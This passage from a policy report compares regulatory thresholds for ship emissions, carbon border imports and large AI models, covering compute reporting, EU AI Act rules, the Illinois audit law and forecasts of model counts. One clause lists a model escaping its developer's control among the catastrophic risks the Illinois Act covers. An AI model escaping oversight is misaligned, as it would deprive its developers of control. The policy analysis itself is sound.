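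General cargo ships have had to monitor their emissions since 2025, so their companies bear much of the administrative cost whether or not the ships join the EU ETS. Joining adds mainly the work of buying and surrendering allowances, and surrendering them took only four hours a year at Dutch installations. Starting with monitoring alone makes a later extension look cheaper, because companies have already paid for the plans and data systems. That is a fair reason to extend the system, provided the monitoring was worth having even without the extension.

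At five times the cost per tonne, small ships would still be a poor choice if the only aim were to cover emissions cheaply, but the Commission's main reasons concern how companies respond to the threshold.

Take two cargo ships that each emit 4,000 tonnes a year on voyages between EU ports, one of 4,900 gross tonnage and one of 5,100. At 70 euros a tonne, the owner of the larger ship pays 280,000 euros a year for allowances and the owner of the smaller one pays nothing. If monitoring costs 10,000 euros a year, the carbon price accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. (The example is the author's own, and its numbers are illustrative.)

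The smaller ship can therefore undercut the larger one without being any cleaner, and a company ordering a new ship has a good reason to stay just below the limit. If cargo moves to smaller ships, which generally burn more fuel per tonne of cargo, emissions could even rise. A comparison of today's ships and emissions leaves out any effect the threshold has on which ships companies use.

In the legal text of its proposal, the Commission justifies including small ships by the effectiveness of the system and fair competition with larger ships, but in the financial statement it gives the aim as addressing evasion. Fair competition is the better supported reason, because the unfairness follows directly from charging one ship and not the other. The claim that evasion occurs is empirical, and the Commission could test it by comparing orders for ships just below and just above 5,000 gross tonnage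 before and after 2024.

A container ship from Asia could also evade the rules by stopping just outside the EU, so that only the last short leg of its journey counted as a voyage to an EU port. The EU ETS already ignores stops at certain neighbouring ports that mainly transfer containers between ships. Because companies can adapt to this threshold too, the Commission would lower the required share of such transfers from 65% to 50%, add suitable ports within 150 nautical miles of an EU port, and review the list every year instead of every two years.

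Shipping Telegraph's *European Commission reviews plan to apply EU ETS to smaller ships* (2026) reports that Danish Shipping, an employers' organisation, welcomed the lower limit because it would make competition fairer. The organisation's members already pay for allowances and have an interest in seeing smaller competitors pay too, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The SASHA Coalition's *EU ETS proposal*, a campaign group's response, criticises the exemption for ferries because they are among the easiest ships to electrify. It cites modelling in which the exemption could reduce the uptake of batteries in electric ferries by 8%. The objection is serious because a carbon price does most good where companies have a clean alternative. However, small ferries often serve islands that have no other connection, and their passengers would probably pay part of the cost. Collecting emissions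 data from 2029 would give the Commission better evidence for its report in 2031.

Bureau Veritas (2026), which inspects and certifies ships, expects the changes to enter into force in 2028 or 2029.

### The 50-tonne exemption for importers

The EU's carbon border charge, formally the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, applies to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must declare the emissions from making the goods and buy certificates to cover those emissions at a price linked to EU allowances. The charge is meant to stop production from moving to countries without a carbon price.

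At first, the law exempted only consignments worth up to 150 euros. A workshop that imported a few boxes of steel bolts might have had to ask a foreign factory for emissions data. Regulation (EU) 2025/2083, adopted in October 2025, replaced that limit with an annual one. An importer is now exempt if it imports no more than 50 tonnes of iron and steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser combined in a calendar year. The exemption does not cover hydrogen or electricity.

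The Commission derived the 50 tonnes from a target for coverage. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. Use customs records to find the weight of each type of goods that every importer brings in.
2. Multiply the weights by average emissions per tonne for each type to estimate each importer's emissions.
3. Rank the importers by total weight.
4. Find the highest weight limit at which the importers above it still account for at least 99% of the emissions.

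The Commission estimated that the rule would exempt about 182,000 importers, 90% of the total, while keeping more than 99% of emissions covered. Even if the exempt importers accounted for a full 1% of emissions, each of the roughly 20,000 that remained would account, on average, for about 890 times the emissions of an exempt one (own calculations). Very few regulators face a population this unequal, so this exemption is easier to defend than most.

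The 99% target still leaves some small importers with a high cost per tonne. Suppose a company imports 51 tonnes of steel and spends 5,000 euros a year on the declaration. If producing each tonne of steel emitted about 2 tonnes of CO2, the company pays about 49 euros in administrative costs per tonne of CO2. (The emission factor and the declaration cost are illustrative.) That is not far below the assumed 70-euro allowance price, and about 100 times what EPA accepted for a facility at its threshold, ignoring exchange rates and inflation. A higher weight limit might have exempted thousands more importers with little loss of coverage, but the 99% target doesn't allow it.

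The argument for such high coverage is stronger for a border charge than for a reporting programme. EU steelmakers compete directly with imports, so exempt imports can take business from producers that pay for their emissions. The same concern about competition led the Commission to include small ships.

An importer that exceeds 50 tonnes has to declare all the goods it brought in that year, including the first 50 tonnes. In the example, the last tonne of steel would trigger a charge of about 7,100 euros on all 102 tonnes of CO2, ignoring any reduction for free allowances (own calculation). A company could try to avoid this by importing through several subsidiaries. Customs and national authorities therefore monitor import volumes, and the law treats artificially splitting imports as circumvention.

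### What each threshold measures

The three thresholds differ in how closely they follow emissions and in how easily a company can tell whether it is above them.

| | American facilities | Ships in the EU ETS | Importers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year | 5,000 gross tonnage; 400 proposed for some types | 50 tonnes of goods a year |
| What it measures | Emissions | Enclosed volume | Weight |
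| Where the figure comes from | The operator's own estimate | The ship's tonnage certificate | Customs records |
| Response to changes in the population | None built in | Occasional legal review | Annual recalculation |

A threshold in tonnes of emissions is the most accurate kind, but it requires some of the work it is meant to spare small companies. An operator near 25,000 tonnes has to estimate its emissions every year to find out whether it must report them. A shipping company or an importer can use existing documents to check whether it is over its threshold.

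Under these convenient thresholds, companies with very different emissions receive the same treatment. A small tanker that sails all year can emit more than a larger ship that spends months in port. Fifty tonnes of aluminium made with coal power can cause many times the emissions of fifty tonnes of cement. The EU's 20-megawatt entry rule for installations has the same weakness. For importers, the 99% target reduces the problem, since the Commission accounts for the different emissions of each type of goods when it sets the weight limit.

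The thresholds also differ in how they respond to change. EPA's threshold has been 25,000 tonnes since 2009, although about 38% fewer facilities now report than estimated in the draft rule (own calculation). Part of that gap is probably because the final rule was narrower. The shipping threshold changes only if the EU amends the law. The 2023 revision of the ETS Directive required a review in 2026, but under the proposed timetable small cargo ships would start surrendering allowances seven years after large ones.

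For importers, the Commission repeats the calculation every year with the latest customs data and changes the limit if the result differs from the current one by more than 15 tonnes. A limit of 50 tonnes would therefore change only if the new figure were below 35 or above 65. The margin spares companies from small annual adjustments, while the recalculation keeps coverage from falling far below 99% if large importers split up or trade shifts to smaller ones.

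This method fixes the share of emissions covered and lets the number of companies vary. If imports became more evenly spread, the threshold would fall and many more small companies would have to file declarations, however much that cost them. A regulator could prevent this by also setting a maximum cost for each additional tonne covered. Under a fixed threshold, the number of companies covered instead grows with the activity being measured, which for a compute threshold could happen within a few years.

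## Reporting and audit laws for large AI developers

Most laws on large AI models start at a fixed amount of training compute, much as EPA's reporting rule starts at 25,000 tonnes of emissions. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in 2024, the EU's AI Act contains one, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. These rules involve two kinds of work: reporting a model's training compute to a regulator, and assessing the model's dangers and showing that the company manages them.

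| Rule | Compute threshold | Reporting of compute | Independent safety audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | 10^26 operations | Quarterly notice of runs above the threshold | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | An estimate for each model above the threshold | No |
| California and New York | 10^26 operations | Not among the main duties | No |
| Illinois | 10^26 operations | None | Every year from 2028 |

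None of these rules provides for a routine independent check of a developer's compute figure. We also can't infer much about the cost of one kind of work from an estimate for the other.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent some of them a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to report if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

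- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with links between machines faster than 300 gigabits a second

The cluster threshold covers the capacity to train a large model, whether or not the owner uses it for that. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. At half its peak speed, that cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days (own calculations), so the two thresholds are well matched. A large cluster is also much harder to hide than a training run.

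Reporting would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, the company emails the bureau a notice of the training runs and clusters it plans for the next six months.
2. The bureau replies with questions. These cover the training and the security around it, who holds the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and the results of tests in which people try to make the model do something dangerous.
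3. The company answers within 30 days. It has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one.
4. A company with no more activity above the thresholds confirms this by email every quarter. After seven such emails in a row, it can stop.

The last step is a cheaper version of EPA's waiting period, with a short email in place of a full report.

### What 5,000 hours would have bought

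The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Each company would spend about 333 hours a year if there were 15 of them, or 1,000 hours if there were five. The average Dutch installation in the EU ETS spends a similar amount of staff time, about 550 hours a year (own calculations).

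That estimate may well be too low. Questions about security and dangerous capabilities would involve senior engineers and lawyers, and the department gave no breakdown of the hours. But these companies could afford to report even if the true figure were ten times higher. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 56 million hours of H100 time at half the peak speed, which costs 112 million dollars at an assumed 2 dollars an hour. A company that spent 3,330 hours a year on reporting, at 150 dollars an hour, would pay about 500,000 dollars, or less than 0.5% of the cost of a single run (own calculations).

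The 5,000 hours cover the whole questionnaire, and compute is a small part of it. The proposed text didn't list a run's total compute among the topics the bureau had to ask about. If the estimate is right, reporting compute alone would take fewer hours.

The proposal gave small companies no exemption beyond its computing-power threshold. The department certified that the rule would not significantly affect many small businesses (in this industry, those with annual revenue of up to 47 million dollars) because they can't afford enough computing power to reach the threshold.

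*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, objected that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first point is correct and applies to every law in this section. The second was weak at the time because at most 15 companies were over the thresholds, and the department described them all as well-resourced. It would become stronger if the threshold stayed at 10^26 while computing got cheaper, although the department intended to update it.

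President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). This removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. The department had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports from companies and inspect their records. Revoking the order didn't change that law, so a later president could order a similar survey as long as Congress keeps the law in force.

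### The AI Act's two compute thresholds

The AI Act uses compute to sort models into two groups, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how. A model usually counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider (the company that puts it on the EU market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

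The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could have a significant impact on the EU market. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The Commission can apply the same rules to a model below 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

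The Commission first proposed 10^22 as the lower threshold, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick. It raised the threshold because several of its example models below 10^23 came from universities and non-profit research groups, and it did not consider these models representative of those the Act was meant to cover.

The Commission chose compute partly because companies can easily calculate it, and it wanted to limit the burden on the many that have to check whether the law applies to them. Like other convenient measures, such as a ship's tonnage, compute is an imperfect proxy. For example, a model that only transcribes speech can take 10^24 FLOP to train without being general-purpose. The guidelines therefore allow a model above the threshold to be exempt and a model below it to be covered. Pistillo and colleagues likewise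 recommend using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and updating it over time.

### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. It may therefore hear about a model months before training ends.

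The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe the estimation method. It is the closest to an emissions report among the rules in this section, but the provider submits it only once for each model and needs no verifier. The provider also chooses its own method, which doesn't need approval as an emissions monitoring plan does.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's development, because later training counts towards the same total. A company that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run and 2 × 10^24 on further training would have to notify the Commission.

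### What counts as training compute

Providers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to include and what to leave out:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the company discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
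| Training other models whose weights become part of this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

In the earlier example, a training run's declared compute was lower than what the chips performed. Because of the last item, the declared figure is correct under the EU's rules. An auditor working from a data centre's records would have to subtract the repeated calculations before comparing the total with the declared figure.

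Excluding the larger model is more questionable. Companies often train a small model to imitate a big one, a technique called distillation. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a large model that it keeps for internal use, then 5 × 10^24 on a smaller copy that it sells in the EU. The smaller model is below the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from the larger one. The compute that the large model uses to generate private training data for the small one does count, which narrows this gap without closing it. (The example is the author's own.)

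### Two ways to estimate compute

The guidelines give a formula for each of the two methods mentioned earlier. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the average share of that speed they achieve (U):

compute = N × L × H × U

The architecture method suits many language models. It uses the number of parameters (P), which are the values the model learns, and the number of tokens (D), the short pieces of text it trains on:

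compute ≈ 6 × P × D

Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed. The hardware method gives about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model has 200 billion parameters and trains on 8 trillion tokens, the architecture method gives 9.6 × 10^24. The two estimates differ by only 7%, but one is above the threshold and the other below it. (The example and calculations are the author's own.)

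The guidelines accept any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure, while a low-emission installation in the EU ETS must know its fuel use to within 7.5%. With a 30% margin, a model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold (own calculation). A company in this range has a reason to prefer the method that gives the lowest number.

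A wide margin of error in a compute estimate matters mostly near the threshold. A model estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP has the same duties whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 × 10^25, so a compute auditor could reasonably accept rough figures for models far from the threshold. Errors in emissions figures matter for factories of any size, because a factory that underestimates its emissions by 30% surrenders 30% too few allowances.

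An omission could cause a bigger error than either formula. For example, the architecture method leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the company adds it separately. An auditor would probably learn more by asking what the company left out than by checking the speed of its chips.

### How the EU treats smaller companies

Neither compute threshold depends on a company's revenue or number of employees. Smaller companies get relief in other ways.

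Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. If the company can't find out how much compute the original training used, and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that, so this rule probably spares more companies from a provider's duties than any other relief in the Act.

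The Commission has also promised to give "particular consideration" to companies putting a systemic-risk model on the market for the first time. This is helpful, but it doesn't specify which tasks they can skip, as Article 47 does for operators of small factories, so new AI developers have to ask.

A provider can also argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk group despite passing 10^25 FLOP. It has to show, with evidence such as benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Because the Commission compares each model with the best ones available at the time, this argument should become easier for developers just above the threshold as the leading models improve. But preparing the case takes work, which large companies can handle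 more easily.

### Enforcement in the EU

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can order a company to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model from the market, and it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

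The 15 million euros is the higher amount for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. The maximum fine is therefore 3% of turnover for a larger company but 30% for one with a turnover of 50 million euros (own calculations). Like a fixed administrative cost, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for small companies, though the Commission can impose much less.

The guidelines do not estimate these costs. The compute notification is probably cheap, because a developer already knows how many chips it used and for how long. Evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities and securing it against theft should cost far more. A single estimate for the whole systemic-risk group would therefore not help much to price a compute audit.

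### California and New York

California's legislature first passed a bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over 100 million dollars in compute. Its successor, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, SB 53 applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model above the threshold, and places greater duties on "large" ones, those with annual revenue of more than 500 million dollars.

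New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a model must also have cost more than $100 million in compute. New York has amended the Act since passing it, so anyone relying on the cost test should confirm it in the amended text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized".

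A cost test currently makes little difference. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10^26 operations costs 112 million dollars, so a model that meets one test will usually meet the other. If the cost per operation halved, however, a developer could use about 1.8 × 10^26 operations before spending 100 million dollars (own calculation). The effective threshold would rise as computing got cheaper, without new legislation. But a regulator would have to check prices as well as operations, and a company that owns its chips can choose how to spread their cost over several years.

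California and New York mainly require developers to publish information. Their laws and parts of the AI Act share duties that include assessing risks, publishing reports on models and reporting incidents, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Both states require developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks and update it every year, but Akerman, another law firm, points out that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a company follows its plan.

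This resembles the self-verification that Britain allows small emitters, but without the regulator's audits. It is also weaker than the British arrangement because emissions reports at least contain numbers that someone can compare with a gas bill.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has a similar requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

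The Act covers "catastrophic" risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Its duties depend on the developer's size:

| Duty | Frontier developer (over 10^26 operations) | Large frontier developer (also over 500 million dollars in revenue) |
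|---|---|---|
| Basic report on each new model | Yes | Yes, with a summary of its risk assessments |
| Report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts, and pay a fee | No | From 2027 |
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | No | From 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | No | From 2028 |

The audit works much like emissions verification. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, judges whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

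The EU ETS requires emissions verifiers to be accredited, while an Illinois auditor needs only "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with experts on AI safety. A developer that dislikes one auditor's findings can therefore hire another the next year, and no outside body needs to have approved either. Emissions verifiers check a reported figure against a detailed method, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether a company did what its own safety plan promised, so the audit is easier to pass if the plan is vague.

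### What Illinois will cost developers

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which records the bill's progress up to 30 May 2026, lists no fiscal note. A fiscal note would mainly estimate the state's spending, but the larger cost is the auditor's fee, which the companies pay.

The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours can't fill that gap because they cover companies answering questions about themselves, while an auditor must read the documents behind the answers and test whether staff follow the procedures. The Act also lets a developer protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and limiting note-taking, which will add hours. Qualified auditors may also be scarce at first. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluation of AI models is still developing and that methods may be inconsistent.

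Each large developer also pays a "pro rata share" of what the state's emergency management agency spends on running the Act, though the amount is hard to predict. The Act doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. Equal shares would make the fee another fixed cost, but a modest one. For example, if the agency spent 2 million dollars a year and split it equally among ten developers, each would pay 200,000 dollars, or 0.04% of revenue for a company at the 500-million-dollar threshold.

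A developer could comply with the Illinois Act by following a federal law instead, if that law sets equivalent requirements, including for audits, and the agency recognises it. This would save the developer some duplicate work.

A company that fails to hire an auditor can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act (own calculation). If an audit were very expensive, the penalty alone might not be enough to make a company hire an auditor, although a large company would also consider its reputation.

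### Revenue as a threshold

A revenue threshold is unusual compared with the thresholds in carbon markets, which are based on emissions or something close to them. Its main advantage is that it protects companies for which an audit would be a real burden, and accountants already check revenue.

But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could raise a billion dollars from investors and train a model using well over 10^26 operations while having almost no sales. Illinois would not require it to have a safety plan or an audit, even though its model could be as capable as those of its largest competitors. A company that can pay 112 million dollars for a training run can probably also pay for an audit of its safety practices, so the revenue test protects few companies beyond those the compute threshold already exempts.

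The test also uses only the previous year's revenue. A company whose revenue falls from $510 million to $490 million no longer counts as large the following year, even though its models remain in use. EPA's waiting period avoids this problem for factories. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer in the audit system for as long as it offers a model it trained while it was large.

### Who checks the compute figure?

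Illinois counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major changes towards the 10^26 threshold. It doesn't say how to treat synthetic data or how accurate the estimate must be. Take a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of training and another 2 × 10^25 for generating private training data. The EU's method gives 1.1 × 10^26, while a narrow reading of the Illinois Act gives 9 × 10^25 and leaves the model outside the law. (The example is the author's own.)

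The developer makes this calculation itself and doesn't have to submit the result, either in the report on a new model or in the ownership statement. The auditor might look at compute to decide which of a company's models the law covers, but a company that calculates that all its models fall below the threshold never has to hire an auditor. The state would then depend on investigators or on employees, whom the Act protects from retaliation if they report violations.

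The British opt-out had a similar weakness, but there the regulator knew every site and could audit it. Illinois could get some of the same knowledge by requiring any company whose largest model passes, say, 3 × 10^25 operations to submit a one-page estimate. That would be far cheaper than a safety audit, and the state would learn which companies were approaching the threshold.

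## How many developers a compute-audit regime would cover

Published estimates, excluding openly speculative ones, show only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, training models with more than 10^26 FLOP, though the true number is probably about five. About 13 developers have passed 10^25 FLOP. These counts come from lists of models and their developers because forecasters have counted models rather than companies.

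### Forecasting the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. It uses a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. A model counts as notable if, for example, it has more than 1,000 citations, cost over a million dollars to train or has a million monthly users. Kumar and Manning fitted the forecast to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because its records looked incomplete.

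The forecast has three steps:

1. Project the total computing used for AI. One earlier forecast had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year.
2. Assign part of that total to training models for release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for users, experiments and other work.
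3. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years.

The third step uses a simple formula:

share of compute = m^k

Here m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, and the share covers all models of that size or smaller. Past values of k lie between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models up to a tenth the size of the largest use 10% of the compute, and larger models use the other 90%.

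In 2023, the models in the database used about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25. Models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP accounted for about 90% of the total. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At that size, the compute used in the range would be enough for about eight models (own calculation), compared with the 11 in the database.

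For future years the size of the largest model is unknown. Kumar and Manning assumed that it would use between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, and ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median number of models at the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the results:

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
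|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

These are running totals, so a model from 2023 still counts in 2028. An auditor's workload depends more on the number of new models. At the median, developers would release 22 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028 (own calculation).

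### How far to trust the forecast

Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and their 90% ranges contained every count they checked. However, they had already used data from those years to choose the method's settings, which makes the result weaker evidence of the method's accuracy. Some of the ranges were also very wide, such as 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023.

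The results depend heavily on how compute is spread across models. The database misses many small models, and a model of 10^25 FLOP will be small by 2028. When Kumar and Manning corrected for this by shifting compute strongly towards smaller models, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 rose from 165 to 359, while the median above 10^26 rose only from 81 to 113. They report identical results for two other tests, one with a larger share of compute for training and one with a milder shift towards small models, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

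A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), works in the opposite direction, first projecting the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then distributes each year's expected notable models, whose number grows by 18% a year, across sizes according to the historical pattern. The median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 80 by 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24 and 47. By 2030 the median reaches 235, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one.

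In both forecasts, a fixed threshold soon covers many more models, but the forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also leave out models that developers never disclose. A compute audit might well include those, since a company can train a large model only for internal use.

### A threshold that moves with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date, such as one that covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They expect this rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. The 90% ranges run from about 6 to 35.

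| New models covered each year | Median, 2025–2028 |
|---|---|
| At least 32% of the largest run | 6–8 |
| At least 10% of the largest run | 14–16 |
| At least 3% of the largest run | 20–24 |

The count stays level because total compute drops out of the calculation. For the 10% rule, it is roughly

number of models = share of compute used near the top ÷ (largest model's share × 0.32)

The 0.32 is the size of a typical model in the top band relative to the largest. If the top band uses 90% of training compute and the largest model uses 20%, about 14 models are covered. If the largest model uses only 5%, about 56 are covered (own calculations). The industry's total compute does not affect these results, so growth in computing would not by itself increase the number of models covered. That number depends on how many companies can afford to train models near the largest size.

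A stable number would make it easier for an agency to plan its staffing. Kumar and Manning point out that whether the rule is also safer depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after a competitor trains another with fifty times as much compute.

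Someone also has to know the size of the largest run. If a developer keeps a record-breaking run secret, the official threshold is too low. If it tells only the regulator, other companies can't work out whether they are covered. The regulator could solve this by publishing a new threshold once a year, as the European Commission does for importers. Epoch AI avoids a cut-off ratio by defining a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest when it came out. That keeps the number of models almost fixed, but a developer can't be sure whether its model qualifies until it knows what everyone else has trained.

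### What the counts show so far

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. This fits the forecast of 45 by the end of that year.

The forecast for 10^26 FLOP is harder to check. Epoch AI's 2026 table of language models lists GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10^26), Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26) and Grok 4 (5.0 × 10^26) above that level. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list also gave Claude Opus 4 a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, but the 2026 table gives no figure for it. All four came out in 2025, and Kumar and Manning expected between three and 11 for that year. They expected at least 12 by the end of 2026, but there is no known estimate from Epoch AI or a developer for any closed frontier model released in 2026. The table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Muse Spark, for example. On 22 September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok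 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Estimates may have appeared since, so the database is worth checking again before relying on these counts.

The known count is low partly because of a lack of published figures and partly because some developers chose to train smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of its figure for GPT-4.5 (own calculation), though it calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies were putting much of their compute into experiments before committing to very large runs. Grok 4 had used more training data than any other model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors.

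Kumar and Manning's forecast assumes that 40% of AI computing goes into training released models. If experiments take a larger share than the forecast assumes, fewer models will pass the threshold. The true count for 2026 is probably above the three or four known models by a wide margin and below the forecast's median of 24, but there isn't enough public evidence to confirm either bound.

### From models to developers

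Epoch AI leaves forecasting the number of developers to future research. As a starting point, the 33 models on its list come from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 models each. OpenAI trained eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five, which together make up 58% of the list (own calculations). Alibaba is a thirteenth developer, since the newer table puts its Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

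In the table below, "published" means Epoch AI or the developer has published a figure above the threshold, and "speculative" means Epoch AI calls the only such figure speculative. "Inferred" means the company probably exceeds the threshold, judging by its computing capacity, and "unlikely" is also an inference. Revenue figures come from company accounts where they exist, and from company statements or press reports for private companies.

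| Developer | Highest published estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above 500 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-4.5: 3.8 × 10^26 | Published | Published | Yes |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4: 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative); Grok 3: 3.5 × 10^26 | Published | Published | Yes, with affiliates (inferred) |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Published | Speculative | Yes |
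| Google (US) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 × 10^25 | Published | Inferred | Yes |
| Meta (US) | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25 | Published | Inferred | Yes |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron-4 340B: 1.8 × 10^25 | Published | Unknown | Yes |
| Microsoft (US) | None | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao-pro: 2.5 × 10^25 | Published | Unknown | Yes |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | Speculative | Unknown | Yes |
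| Huawei (China) | Pangu Ultra: 1.1 × 10^25 | Published | Unknown | Yes |
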